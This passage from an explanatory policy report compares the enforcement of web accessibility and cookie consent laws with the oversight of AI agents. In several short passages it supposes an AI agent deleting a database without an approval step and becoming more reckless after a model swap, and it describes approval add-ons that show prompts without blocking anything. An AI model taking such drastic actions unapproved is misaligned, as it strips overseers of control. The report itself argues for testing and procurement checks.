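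The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, revived the lawsuit in January 2019. According to Disability World's *Serial plaintiffs versus individual plaintiffs* (2026), the court held that the ADA covered the website and app because they were closely enough connected to physical restaurants. The judges also thought the general duty in the law had given Domino's fair notice, and that a court could order the company to follow WCAG even though no regulation required it. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal. In 2021, the district court found that the website broke the law, ordered Domino's to bring it up to WCAG 2.0 and awarded Robles $4,000 under a California statute. The two sides were still arguing about the app when they settled in 2022, nearly six years after the complaint.

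Business Law Today explains that most lawsuits over inaccessible websites settle early, because companies have few defences and a trial costs far more than settling. A settlement often commits the company to meeting WCAG by a set date, so the standard spreads through private contracts that outsiders seldom see.

Courts still disagree about whether accessibility law covers businesses that exist only online. According to a 2020 summary by the law firm Snell & Wilmer, four regional appeals courts, including the one for California, required a connection to a physical location, while courts in three other regions, including those covering New York and Illinois, did not. A shop with no premises may therefore owe blind customers an accessible website in Chicago but not in Los Angeles. Nakata (2026), in *Accessibility Legal Update August 2026*, still found that the outcome of a case depended on where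 the plaintiff had filed it. A company can also win on jurisdiction without changing its website.

### Counting the suits

Launey and Vu, of the law firm Seyfarth Shaw, counted 3,117 federal lawsuits over website accessibility in 2025, up 27% from 2,452 in 2024. Their count was 814 in 2017 and peaked at 3,255 in 2022. New York's federal courts received the most suits in 2025, with 1,021, followed by Florida's with 961 and Illinois's with 585, while California's received four.

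Launey and Vu search a news service's records of new federal cases for keywords, then remove the irrelevant ones by hand. They do not count suits in state courts or demand letters, in which a lawyer threatens to sue and the company may pay before anyone files a case. California's total is tiny because it leaves out state suits. *Who gets sued* (LoPresti, 2026) compares it with a count by another tracking company, EcomBack, which found 787 suits there when it included state courts. The federal count now misses more suits in New York too, where many plaintiffs have switched to state courts because federal judges have begun to ask for more evidence that a plaintiff has grounds to sue.

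Other trackers reach different totals. One comes from UsableNet's *2025 Year-End Digital Accessibility Lawsuit Report*, whose publisher sells accessibility services.

| Tracker | What it counts | Suits in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Launey and Vu | Websites; federal courts | 3,117 |
| EcomBack | Websites; federal and state courts | 3,948 |
| UsableNet | Websites, apps and video; federal courts and key state courts, to 15 December | 5,114 |

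The trackers disagree even on whether the federal total rose or fell. Launey and Vu report a 27% rise, while UsableNet reports a slight fall. LoPresti notes that none of the three explains how it treats a case that appears in both state and federal court. In *European Accessibility Act 2026*, Satish M (2026) cites the company AudioEye's count of 26,253 accessibility lawsuits in 2025. That is about five times UsableNet's total, so AudioEye probably counts a wider range of cases.

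The figures for 2026 cover only part of the year. Vu and colleagues counted 5,006 federal Title III suits in the first half, 9% more than in the first half of 2025, but their count includes suits about physical barriers as well as websites. Equidox's *2026 Midyear Accessibility Lawsuits* (2026) cites UsableNet data that put digital suits on course to pass 6,000 for the year, a rise of nearly 20%. EcomBack's count of 1,037 suits in the first quarter suggests slower growth. Four quarters at that rate would give about 4,150, or 5% more than in 2025.

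The newest monthly figure comes from Accessibility.com's *October 2026 website accessibility lawsuit report* (2026), which counted 160 federal suits in October, up 8% from September. Launey and Vu counted 281 for October 2025, but the difference does not show that filings collapsed, because Accessibility.com's counts have run lower for years. Its *2023 Website Accessibility Lawsuit Complete Report* (2024) found 2,281 suits in federal and state courts together, while Launey and Vu found 2,794 in federal courts alone.

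### Whether a suit improves the website

Little research has examined what happens to a website after someone sues its owner. In one study, researchers measured accessibility barriers on archived pages from five organisations in the years around their lawsuits, covering each home page and the pages one level below it. They compared each organisation's results with those of a random group of websites and a similar company in the same industry that nobody had sued. The evidence suggested that the lawsuits had improved the websites of Southwest Airlines, Priceline and Atlanta's transit authority, but it was weaker for AOL and the jewellery chain Claire's.

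Five convenient examples can't establish an average effect. Southwest is also an odd example of successful litigation, because a judge dismissed the suit against it in 2002. If the suit improved the website, it must have done so through bad publicity or the fear of another suit.

Practitioners disagree less than one might expect about whether legal threats improve accessibility. In *Drive-by demand letters and lawsuit threats do not help advance accessibility*, Groves criticizes mass legal threats but concedes that they have a "very real and almost immediate effect" on accessibility. Groves is an accessibility consultant, though, and may overestimate this effect because consultants mostly meet the companies that respond to threats by hiring one.

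Repeat suits look like evidence against a lasting effect. UsableNet counted 1,427 suits in 2025 against companies that had been sued before, which it reports as 45% of federal filings. But if the 1,427 include state cases, the better comparison is with all 5,114 suits, which gives 28%. That would fit the monthly figures in UsableNet's *ADA Accessibility Lawsuit Tracker* (2026), where 135 of the 444 suits in March 2026 (30%) were against previously sued defendants.

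Some of these companies presumably paid, did little and let the problems return, but a second suit does not prove that the first one failed. The number of companies that have already been sued grows every year, so the share of repeat defendants would tend to rise even if every website improved a little. Plaintiffs also prefer busy websites, where they can more easily show a real reason to visit. And a settlement binds only the people who signed it. In 2018, an appeals court ruled that a settlement between the restaurant chain Hooters and one blind customer did not prevent another from suing while the company was still repairing its website.

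Large online retailers face the most pressure from lawsuits. UsableNet found that plaintiffs sued 36% of the top 500 in 2025, although companies with less than $25 million in annual revenue still made up 64% of all defendants. Larger companies' share of defendants grew from 27% in 2023 to 36% in 2025. If fear of lawsuits improves websites, the improvement should appear first among the top 500 retailers. Scanning their websites every year and matching the results to court records would be cheap and far more informative than another count of filings.

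A smaller business is unlikely to be sued in any given year, and nearly all of its competitors' websites also fail accessibility standards. If it does receive a demand letter, settling ends the immediate threat, while rebuilding the checkout page costs money and does not rule out another letter.

### Two views of serial plaintiffs

A private plaintiff who wins under Title III can get a court order and legal fees but no damages, as a defence lawyer explains in Brann & Isaacson's *Boston 25 News* (2026). A few states add damages, such as California's minimum of $4,000. Legal fees are therefore most of the money at stake, and a lawyer who settles quickly collects them whether or not anyone checks the website afterwards.

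This arrangement rewards filing many lawsuits. Accessibility.com examined 92 of the October 2026 complaints and found that repeat plaintiffs had brought 97% of them. A single law firm had filed 34%, down from 55% the month before. One plaintiff had brought 117 earlier cases.

Lawyers for businesses see these lawsuits as abuse. Weil's *Preserving Protections* describes a small group of law firms filing thousands of "boilerplate lawsuits of questionable merit" for the fees. Barclay Damon's *Website Accessibility Lawsuits* (2026) adds that serial plaintiffs mainly sue small businesses, which can least afford to fight the suits.

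Disability organisations reply that almost nobody would enforce the law without the fees. The government brings very few of these cases, and Title III awards no damages to individuals who sue. Groves, in *Accessibility lawsuits, trolls and scare tactics*, puts more of the blame on developers who, after decades of guidance, still leave images without text alternatives and buttons without useful names.

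Some on the plaintiffs' side are uncomfortable with the mass filings. Lainey Feingold, a disability rights lawyer, writes on her law office's website that lawsuits have played a critical role in advancing accessibility, but that many recent ones are "not civil rights suits at all".

Both camps can be right, because a complaint that a lawyer copied and pasted can still be accurate. Nearly every popular home page fails WebAIM's scan, so a plaintiff can sue almost any shop and have a valid point. Judges therefore can't tell good suits from bad ones just by asking whether the website has barriers.

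Missouri has tried to identify abusive suits by how the plaintiff behaves. Since 28 August 2026, a Missouri business facing a web accessibility suit has been able to sue the plaintiff or the plaintiff's lawyers, and the state's attorney general can sue on its behalf. The court decides whether the original suit was "abusive", meaning that its main purpose was to extract a payment from a defendant who wanted to avoid the cost of a defence. Judges consider, among other things, how many similar suits the plaintiff or law firm has filed, whether they gave notice first and how reasonable their settlement offers were. If judges find abuse, they can order the plaintiff or lawyers to pay the business's legal costs in both cases, plus a penalty of up to three times those costs.

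Under the most important provision, a court will presume that a suit is abusive if the business received written notice and took substantial steps in good faith to fix the problem within 90 days. Vu thinks this effectively forces plaintiffs to wait 90 days before suing. It protects owners who would have fixed their websites if asked, which seems fair, but it also gives other owners a reason to do nothing until they receive a letter. That may be tolerable when a website is missing a label, but a company may not learn that its AI agent lacks an approval step until the agent has deleted a database.

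It will be hard to tell whether the law works. Vu found that one plaintiff, with one law firm, had filed all 121 of Missouri's website suits in 2024 and 2025, so filings could fall to zero if that person stopped. Kansas passed a similar law in 2023, and Vu has found no case brought under it.

### Overlays

An overlay, or accessibility widget, is a script that a website's owner adds to a page, often by pasting in a single line of code. The script changes the page in the visitor's browser after it loads, but leaves the website's own code the same. It may guess at missing text alternatives, add ARIA labels or show an icon that opens a panel for enlarging text and increasing contrast.

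Some of these repairs can help. A script can specify a missing page language or darken pale text reliably enough. It is much less reliable when the repair depends on meaning or behaviour, such as which photo detail matters to a customer or what should happen when someone presses Enter on a custom menu. Many blind visitors also already use a screen reader set up to suit them. UsableNet's *2025 MidYear Report* (2025) warns that overlay panels can interrupt screen reader navigation and create new barriers.

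UsableNet competes with overlay sellers, but disabled people have reported similar dissatisfaction. In WebAIM's 2021 survey of accessibility practitioners, 67% of respondents, and 72% of those with disabilities, rated overlays as not very or not at all effective. Many respondents earn a living by fixing websites in other ways, so the survey is not neutral either. In a better test, disabled customers would try to buy the same item with the overlay on and off.

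Websites that use overlays still get sued. LoPresti cites EcomBack data showing that 983 of the 3,948 suits in 2025 (24.9%) concerned websites with an overlay widget, up from 22.7% the year before. UsableNet's monthly figures add up to 1,416 such suits.

UsableNet's figures can't establish its conclusion that widgets do not reduce legal risk, because they don't show how many similar websites that nobody sued also use widgets. If a quarter of all comparable shops use one, about a quarter of defendants would have one even if widgets made no difference to the risk. If half of the shops use one, the 24.9% of defendants with widgets would mean that widgets gave considerable protection. Companies may also install a widget because someone has already sued or threatened them, which would make widgets look less effective than they are.

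### The case against accessiBe

accessiBe sells an overlay called accessWidget, which it advertised as able to make any website compliant with WCAG. In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, alleged that this was false or unsubstantiated. It also accused the company of dressing up paid articles and reviews as independent opinions and hiding its connections to the people behind them.

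accessiBe settled with the FTC. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *FTC Settles with accessiBe for Misleading Statements About WCAG Compliance* (2025) reports that the commissioners approved the final order by 3 votes to 0 and announced it on 22 April 2025. accessiBe had to pay $1 million, which the FTC earmarked for customer refunds. The order forbids accessiBe from making misleading claims about its products, including about their WCAG compliance, and from presenting adverts as independent articles. According to a letter from the FTC, accessiBe must also disclose its ties to endorsers and tell customers before they pay about any limits on the domains its automated products cover.

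Roselli (2025), in *FTC Catches up to #accessiBe*, calculated that accessiBe would keep $50.3 million of its 2024 revenue after the payment, which was about 2% of the year's sales. Roselli suggested that other overlay sellers could treat a penalty of that size as a cost of doing business. This seems right about the money but underrates the ban, since a promise to make any website compliant was a large part of what accessiBe was selling. The order binds only accessiBe, though, so for rivals that make the same promise the case is only a warning.

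The FTC could act against accessiBe because WCAG is specific. The company had promised conformance with a published list of criteria, and an investigator could check a customer's page against it. Proving that a company had broken a promise of "meaningful human oversight" of an AI agent would be much harder.

Fear of lawsuits helps explain why so many businesses bought overlays. The people who pay for overlays rarely need them to use a website. A shop owner who has received a demand letter wants the legal threat to go away, and a subscription costs less than having developers rework the website. The owner sees a new icon on the page and perhaps a certificate, both of which look like compliance. Checking whether a blind customer can reach the checkout takes skills that most small businesses don't have. Sellers can therefore compete on price and reassurance, and a seller that admits its product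 fixes only some of the barriers will struggle against one that promises to fix everything.

A company that feared liability for its AI agent's mistakes would be open to the same sales pitch, and might buy an add-on that displays approval prompts and produces tidy logs. It could be a real safeguard if it sat between the agent and its tools and blocked calls until someone approved them. It could also display prompts without blocking anything. The buyer could check by having the agent attempt a harmless imitation of a dangerous command and seeing whether it ran without approval, but a buyer who mainly wants reassurance has little reason to try.

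### The European Accessibility Act

The European Union instead regulates private websites through the European Accessibility Act, a directive that each member state turns into national law. It has applied to online shops and various other products and services since 28 June 2025. Very small firms that provide services are exempt. In practice, companies check their websites against WCAG or a European standard based on it, so they know which technical standard to meet before anyone complains.

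National authorities do much of the enforcement under the directive. Deboisière (2026) reports in *Accessibilité numérique* that France's consumer protection agency has begun inspecting online shops and expects its first results in early 2027. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) reports that Italy's authority first gives companies a deadline to fix their websites and starts formal sanctions only if they miss it. Sweden's regulator expanded its checks from 28 online shops to 39 in March 2026, and Germany has had a dedicated authority since September 2025. Private parties can still send German companies warning letters under competition law.

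Penalties have been scarce. Satish M found no published fines under the Act by late November 2026, about seventeen months after it took effect.

Disability associations moved faster than the French authorities. In July 2025, apiDV and Droit Pluriel sent formal notices to the supermarket companies Auchan, Carrefour and E.Leclerc and the frozen food chain Picard. According to Silktide, which sells accessibility testing software, the associations had collected complaints from visually impaired customers and arranged for blind and partially sighted testers to examine the websites. The associations gave the companies until 1 September to comply, and in November asked the courts for emergency orders.

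In the first ruling, on 5 May 2026, a court in Lille dismissed the associations' case against Auchan's online business because the company was too small. The court applied the threshold from a 2005 French law that covers only businesses with revenue above €250 million, and the Auchan subsidiary's revenue was €144 million in 2024. BCLP's *Understanding French Website Accessibility Laws* (2026) explains that the 2005 law partly overlaps with the new one. The court still called the website's accessibility "fairly low", and the associations' audit had found serious failures in 13 of the 19 sections it examined.

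The associations have appealed. If the Lille court's interpretation is upheld, French companies with revenue between €2 million and €250 million could be exempt from a duty that the directive was meant to impose on them. That would exclude most of the online shops customers are likely to use, apart from the biggest chains.

Carrefour was too large for that defence. It argued instead that its website met about 71% of the criteria in France's accessibility standard, and that full accessibility was hard to maintain on a website that changed daily. On 4 June 2026, a court in Caen rejected both arguments. Silktide (2026) explains that the court treated accessibility as a duty to achieve a result, so a company that measures itself against the French standard must meet every criterion that applies. The court gave Carrefour six months to make its grocery website and app accessible, after which it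 would owe €500 for each day of delay. Carrefour also had to pay €10,000 in damages, according to AccessiWay, another seller of accessibility services.

The 71% figure shows how a measurable standard can still produce flattering numbers. French companies publish their own scores, usually from an auditor they have hired, and can report two. One is the share of criteria that the whole website meets, which determines its legal status. The other averages the results page by page and tends to be higher. Picard's website scored 41% on the first and 57% on the second. A score from 50% to 99% on the legal measure earns the label "partially compliant", which readers could mistake for a pass.

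The six months after the Caen ruling ended on 4 December 2026, and Carrefour had said it planned to reach 100% by the end of the year. A year of delay would cost about €180,000, a trivial sum for a group with annual sales of roughly €90 billion. The order may still matter more than the fine, because it gives the associations a specific result to hold the company to. An American settlement can do the same, but it is often private, and the plaintiff may never return to the website.

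On 30 November 2026, StoreA11y's *Accessibility of French online shops* (2026) reported automated tests of 537 shops, covering up to five pages of each. All the shops had detectable errors, 82% had at least one serious enough to block a purchase, and 91% had not published the accessibility statement that the law requires. StoreA11y, which sells audits, did not test the same shops before June 2025, so its figures can't show whether the Act has improved them. They do show that a clear legal duty, a technical standard and a regulator have not been enough to make most shops comply in the first year and a half.

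## Government purchasing rules for accessible software and for AI

Lawsuits and inspections usually come after a website is built. A large customer can act earlier by refusing to buy software that disabled people can't use. The US government has required its agencies to buy accessible software for more than two decades, and the results suggest what would happen if agencies could only buy AI agents that have working oversight controls.

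### What US agencies must buy

Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to give disabled employees and members of the public access comparable to everyone else's when they buy, build, maintain or use information technology. The US Access Board, a federal agency, writes the technical standards and last overhauled them in 2017. The standards incorporate levels A and AA of WCAG 2.0, the 2008 version of the web accessibility guidelines, and apply most of its criteria to documents and software as well as websites. W3C has since published versions 2.1 and 2.2, but a federal website can still comply by meeting the 2008 criteria.

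The law allows exceptions. If no product on the market fully meets the standards, an agency may buy the one that "best meets" them. It may also claim that compliance would impose an undue burden or fundamentally alter what it needs. In each case, the agency must give disabled people another way to get the information.

Agencies learn about a product's accessibility mainly from its supplier. The supplier fills in a form called the Voluntary Product Accessibility Template (VPAT), which is published by a technology trade association. For each accessibility criterion, the supplier states whether the product supports it, partially supports it or does not support it, and adds remarks. The completed form is called an accessibility conformance report, and the supplier can write it without an outside tester.

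### One purchase from start to finish

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's buying, asks agencies every year how they handle each stage of buying technology. GSA's *FY 2025 Section 508 Assessment Report* gives the answers of 60 agencies, four of which buy no technology. In those answers, "almost always" means at least 90% of the time.

| Stage | Agencies that almost always do this |
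|---|---|
| Consider accessibility in market research | 38% |
| Put all the relevant requirements in the solicitation | 48% |
| Consider accessibility when evaluating bids | 42% |
| Include contract clauses that hold the supplier to account | 38% |
| Check the delivered product | 30% |
| Raise any defects they find with the supplier | 45% |

The agency first looks at what is on sale and collects conformance reports, which may already be wrong. The supplier may have relied on an automated scan, which misses most failures, or tested an older release. If someone ticked "supports" for keyboard use without trying the calendar from a keyboard, the agency cannot tell from the form.

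The agency then issues the solicitation, a formal invitation to bid that lists the standards the product must meet. Agencies list these standards more consistently than they do anything else in the table, perhaps because they can copy the wording from an earlier purchase. A supplier with a false report can accept the requirements as easily as an honest supplier can.

A false report does the most harm when an agency evaluates bids. If the evaluators read the reports but don't try the products, a supplier who admits that its calendar only partially supports keyboard use looks worse than a rival who wrongly claims full support. The same mistake undermines the "best meets" exception, since the agency may choose the less accessible product thinking it is the better one. Eight agencies told GSA that they had 979 such exceptions in force. About half of all agencies don't track them, so the real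 number is probably higher.

Delivery is the last good moment to catch the problem, because the agency can still refuse to pay. It is also the weakest stage in the table, since almost half of the agencies check deliverables half the time or less.

After that, the agency depends on its own staff to discover the fault. A blind employee who can't operate the calendar may file a complaint, or may just ask a colleague to book the leave. Only 15 agencies received any Section 508 complaints in the year before they answered the survey, and one of them received 81 of the 136 complaints. That is very few for a government whose websites get more than two billion visits a month, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that a product works.

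Agencies told GSA that suppliers' conformance reports "remain inconsistent or unreliable". This is the buyers' opinion and doesn't show how often the reports are wrong. GSA has built a trial version of a shared repository for the reports, which would make an error rate fairly easy to measure. Testers could draw a random sample of reports, obtain the product release that each one covers, and count the criteria that the product fails despite a claim of full support. Publishing the results by supplier would also give careless suppliers a reason to improve.

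### What agencies find when they test

The assessment covers how agencies manage accessibility, how they buy, test and repair technology, and how much of that technology conforms. The 60 agencies assessed themselves, and 152 of their subdivisions answered some of the questions separately. Another 43 agencies did not respond. The last column below is the product of the two before it and shows how much of the technology agencies have tested and found to conform.

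| Type | Estimated total | Tested in the past year | Tested items that fully conform | All items shown to conform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public web pages | 1,675,226 | 37% | 72% | 27% |
| Intranet pages | 4,701 | 53% | 65% | 34% |
| Electronic documents | 4,602,276 | 25% | 38% | 10% |
| Hardware | 1,762,155 | 4% | 83% | 3% |
| Software | 47,104 | 5% | 47% | 2% |

Agencies have recent test results showing full conformance for about one in fifty of their software products, the category closest to AI agents. The totals are rough, since 45% of agencies could not estimate how much software they had. The intranet figure looks far too low for the whole federal government.

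High pass rates can also be misleading. GSA observes that agencies testing a narrow selection of pages tend to report better results than those testing widely. Among the ten most viewed public pages at each agency, only 37% fully conformed, compared with 72% of all the public pages that agencies had tested. Popular pages may be more complicated, but some agencies may also be choosing to test pages they expect to pass.

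GSA scored each agency from 0 to 5 on its practices and results. The average was 3.44 for purchasing, 2.00 for testing and repair, and 1.96 for conformance. Agencies with better testing scores had noticeably better conformance, but those with better purchasing scores did not. GSA concludes that stronger purchasing is not enough without checks and follow-through.

That conclusion is plausible, but the scores are weak evidence for it. The conformance score covers web pages, documents and videos, many of which agencies make themselves, so it is a poor measure of what they buy. Some agencies also scored zero for conformance because they lacked the resources to test anything, so part of the link between testing and conformance comes from the scoring method.

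Few agencies have the staff to do much checking. Seventeen have a full-time manager for their Section 508 programme, 35 have a part-time one who averages 8.9 hours a week on it, and eight have nobody in the role. Only 20% require extra accessibility training for the people who buy technology. Only 12% to 17%, depending on the type of technology, test it with disabled users before release.

It is unclear whether federal web pages are becoming more accessible. In the previous year's assessment, 23% of the most visited public websites and 20% of intranet pages fully conformed, according to Federal News Network's *Five takeaways from GSA's latest Section 508 assessment*. Both figures had fallen from the year before, although agencies were devoting more time and staff to the work. The 2025 figures for the most viewed pages are much higher, at 37% and 41%, but GSA warns against treating this as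 progress because fewer agencies took part and fewer of the participants recorded a zero for lack of resources. In its announcement of the results, *General Services Administration Publishes Annual Governmentwide Section 508 Assessment* (2026), the Access Board wrote that the government still falls short of its legal obligations.

The faster progress of federal websites suggests that Section 508 has helped, but its effect on purchases is much less certain. GSA wants agencies to reject deliverables that fail accessibility requirements, make suppliers fix defects at their own expense, and consider past accessibility when awarding new contracts, but all three measures depend on someone testing the product.

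GSA also asks Congress to consider borrowing from cybersecurity, where a system needs official authorisation before it goes live. This is the most promising of its ideas, because a busy office would find authorisation harder to skip than a check at delivery, since the software can't be used without it. Some agencies have already added accessibility to that review, and they told GSA that they now spot problems sooner. Clear deadlines for repairs also seem to help. About 70% of agencies set none. Most of the others say they usually meet theirs, though they may have been better organised in the first place.

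### A deadline that moved

Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act prohibits state and local governments from excluding disabled people from their services. In April 2024, the Department of Justice adopted a rule that set WCAG 2.1, levels A and AA, as the technical standard for meeting this duty on websites and mobile apps. The rule covers what these governments offer the public, including services they deliver through a supplier's software.

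Governments with populations of 50,000 or more originally had to comply by 24 April 2026. Four days before that date, the Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) moved their deadline to 26 April 2027. Smaller governments, and special districts of any size, have until 26 April 2028, as the University of Tennessee's county advisory service explains in *DOJ Extends WCAG 2.1 AA Compliance Deadlines for Local Governments*.

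On 27 May, opponents of the delay sued to reverse it, according to LFLegal (2026), the website of Lainey Feingold's law office. *Title II Accessibility*, published by Accessibility.com, reports that the case was still pending on 10 November and that the National Federation of the Blind had asked the court to rule without a trial that the extension was unlawful. The basic duty not to discriminate remains in force whatever the court decides, so a resident who can't pay a bill on a city's website can still complain, but for now the rule's specific criteria do not bind the city.

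The delay most benefited the governments that had prepared least. As far as the deadline was concerned, a council that had paid for repairs in time for April 2026 was no better off than a neighbouring council that had waited. Suppliers have probably noticed too, since their customers immediately needed compliant products less urgently.

### What inspection adds

In the UK, an inspector tests public bodies' websites and then comes back. The Government Digital Service's *Accessibility monitoring of public sector websites and mobile apps* (2024) describes the procedure:

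1. Auditors test a sample of pages. Most sites get a short test, in which an auditor runs an automated checker and then tries some common tasks by hand, such as moving through the page with the keyboard. A few get a detailed test against 55 WCAG criteria.
2. The service sends the owner a list of the problems and normally allows 12 weeks to fix them.
3. Auditors retest those problems.
4. The service passes the case to an equality regulator, with advice on whether to consider enforcement.

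Between January 2022 and September 2024, the service tested 1,203 websites and 21 apps. Auditors found problems on all but 10 of the 1,151 sites that had the short test. The law requires owners to publish an accessibility statement listing known problems, and 85% of all the sites and apps already had one, so publishing a statement was evidently much easier than fixing the website.

Owners fixed 16,482 of the 29,787 problems the auditors found, or 55.3%. This understates the effect of the notices. In the short tests, about a third of the problems never got a retest, because the owner had removed the page or had not replied. Of the 17,575 problems that auditors did retest, owners had fixed 13,882:

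13,882 / 17,575 = 79%

Follow-up mattered as much as the first letter. At the 12-week retest, 303 of the sites given a short test had fixed their problems or had a plan to do so soon. After more correspondence, the number rose to 640, about 70% of the completed cases. According to the Central Digital and Data Office's *Accessibility monitoring of public sector websites and mobile apps 2020-2021*, 59% of owners had reached that point in the previous monitoring period.

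Some of these repairs might have happened anyway, since there was no comparison group of websites that auditors tested without telling the owners. But there can't have been many, because British owners fixed more than half of the listed problems within months, far faster than US government home pages have improved. Although the two rates measure different things, the gap is too large for that to explain it.

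A retest covers only the problems on the original list. It can't show whether the owner fixed similar faults elsewhere on the site, or whether the repairs lasted through the next redesign. The regulators' power to act presumably also gave owners a reason to make repairs, so a letter from an inspector without that backing might achieve less.

The procedure would suit AI agents quite well. An inspector could test an agent on its default settings with simulated dangerous commands, then send the maker a list of failures and a date for the retest. The inspector would first need an agreed list of actions that should make an agent stop, just as accessibility auditors have an agreed set of criteria in WCAG.

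### Rules for buying AI

The main federal rules on AI purchases come from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office. It issued two memoranda in April 2025. M-25-22, on purchasing, tells agencies to write contracts that protect their data, avoid dependence on a single supplier and let them monitor how the AI performs. M-25-21, on the use of AI, goes further for "high-impact" systems, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. For those, an agency must:

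- test the system before using it and write an impact assessment
- monitor it afterwards and train the people who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight and intervention, with a fail-safe where practicable
- give the people affected a way to appeal.

These duties produce useful records, and the third does require oversight. But it applies to the agency and doesn't specify how the controls should be designed, so a supplier can't use the memorandum to find out what its product must do. An agency could comply by adding an approval step before each decision or by having a supervisor review a sample every week.

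GSA has written contract terms that bind suppliers directly. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), came out in March and covered purchases of AI capabilities in general. A later draft applied whenever a large language model processed government data. According to PubKGroup, it gave the government ownership of its data, barred suppliers from training models on that data and required them to report incidents within 72 hours. The final version took effect on 19 October. It includes changes that industry groups had requested, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026). In *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, Will (2026) explains that GSA issued the final version as a deviation from the normal purchasing regulations so that contracting staff could use it before the formal rulemaking.

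The law firm Wiley summarises the final text in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The clause explicitly covers agentic systems if the language model is a material feature and handles government data. Suppliers must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. They must also keep evidence that they chose subcontractors carefully, and obtain signed assurances from them. If compliance depends on how an agency sets up the product, the supplier must provide the necessary guidance, documentation and technical capability.

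These terms mainly protect data. A supplier whose agent deletes records without asking anyone could still meet every duty in the previous paragraph. The 72-hour notice applies to violations of the contract, and a deletion that the agent had permission to make might not be one. The duty to help with setup could be more useful, but it supports only the requirements in the clause.

Another part of the clause lets agencies see how a product behaves. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, explains that GSA combines notice of a model change with access to the new model and tests that the buyer runs. Zava advises private companies to copy this structure but warns that they may lack GSA's bargaining power.

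A conformance report describes a product at one moment, but an AI product can behave differently as soon as its supplier replaces the model. An approval step written into the software should survive this change, but automated review by a second model might not, nor might an agent's tendency to ask before doing something drastic. An agency with early access to the new model could repeat its tests before the switch and object if the agent had become more reckless.

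Agencies' record under Section 508 suggests that many won't use the right to test AI agents. They can already test software for accessibility before they accept it, but fewer than a third almost always do. Testing an agent takes more skill than checking a web page, and the tests would have to be repeated for each new model. GSA could run the tests once and share the results with every agency that buys the product, as it plans to share conformance reports.

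European public bodies can use model contract clauses that deal with oversight more directly. A network of public buyers supported by the European Commission updated them in March 2025. The version for high-risk systems follows the AI Act. It requires the supplier to provide automatic logging and to design the system, with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee it effectively. A lighter version covers other systems. The clauses are voluntary, so they bind a supplier only when a public body puts them in a contract.

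The word "effectively" is vague enough that a supplier and a city could both sign the high-risk clauses in good faith and later disagree over whether a weekly report counts as oversight. The city can avoid this by adding its own acceptance test to the contract, such as requiring the delivered agent to halt before every payment until a named official approves it. This requirement takes one sentence to write and a few minutes to check, though it would not show that the official reads the requests.

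### When the buyer wants fewer limits

Government buyers sometimes resist restrictions on AI. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The government argues that a supplier able to influence its models after selling them is a security risk, and an appeals court accepted this argument two to one in September 2026. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that a California court had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

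GSA released the first draft of its AI clause shortly after the break with Anthropic, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). The final clause takes precedence over any supplier policy or terms of service that conflict with it. A supplier that relies on its terms of service to make customers review risky actions could therefore lose that protection in a federal contract if those terms conflict with the clause. An approval step built into the product would keep working until someone at the agency switched it off.

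## Cookie consent banners and browser privacy signals

The cookie banner is the web's closest equivalent to an approval prompt. An agency can switch off an approval step it finds inconvenient, but websites in the European Union are required by law to ask visitors before tracking them. Specialist companies supply about two-thirds of the banners, and the advertising industry has written a specification for passing on visitors' answers. For years, researchers have audited whether websites ask fairly, whether they obey the answer and whether anyone reads the question.

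### What European law requires

A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser. Some record what is in a shopping basket or keep a user logged in, while others let advertising companies recognise the same person on many sites. Under a 2009 amendment, the EU's ePrivacy Directive requires consent before a website stores or reads anything on a visitor's device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the visitor has requested. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" sign of the person's wishes.

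Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, turned this definition into three conditions that software can check:

- The visitor consents through a clear action, such as clicking a button. Scrolling down the page does not count.
- Rejecting everything takes no more clicks than accepting everything.
- No optional box starts out ticked.

A banner can meet all three and still be unlawful, for instance if the website starts tracking before the visitor answers. Regulators also disagree about details. *A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners* (Nouwens, Kristensen and colleagues, 2025) reports that France's regulator treats closing a banner as a refusal but Sweden's does not.

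### How a click becomes a signal

A website with advertising may share data with hundreds of companies, none of which sees the visitor click. In April 2018, IAB Europe, a trade association for online advertising, published the Transparency and Consent Framework to carry the answer to them. Matte, Bielova and Santos (2019), in *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?*, explain how its first version worked:

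1. The website installs a banner from a supplier registered with IAB Europe. The industry calls such a supplier a consent management platform.
2. The visitor accepts or refuses. The supplier's software encodes the answer as a consent string, a short line of text that lists the purposes and the advertisers the visitor has agreed to.
3. The software stores the string in the visitor's browser.
4. Each advertiser's code on the page requests the string from the supplier's software, or receives it as part of a web address.

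Matte and colleagues decoded a string from the French site Télérama that recorded consent to all five of the framework's purposes and to a list of advertisers numbered up to 556.

The string doesn't show the advertiser whether a person clicked anything, just as a host's declaration that it obtains approval wouldn't show an MCP server whether it does. The string also doesn't block anything. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) calls it a fundamental design flaw of online advertising that the website contacts advertisers as usual, attaches the refusal and relies on them to discard the data.

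### Misleading designs

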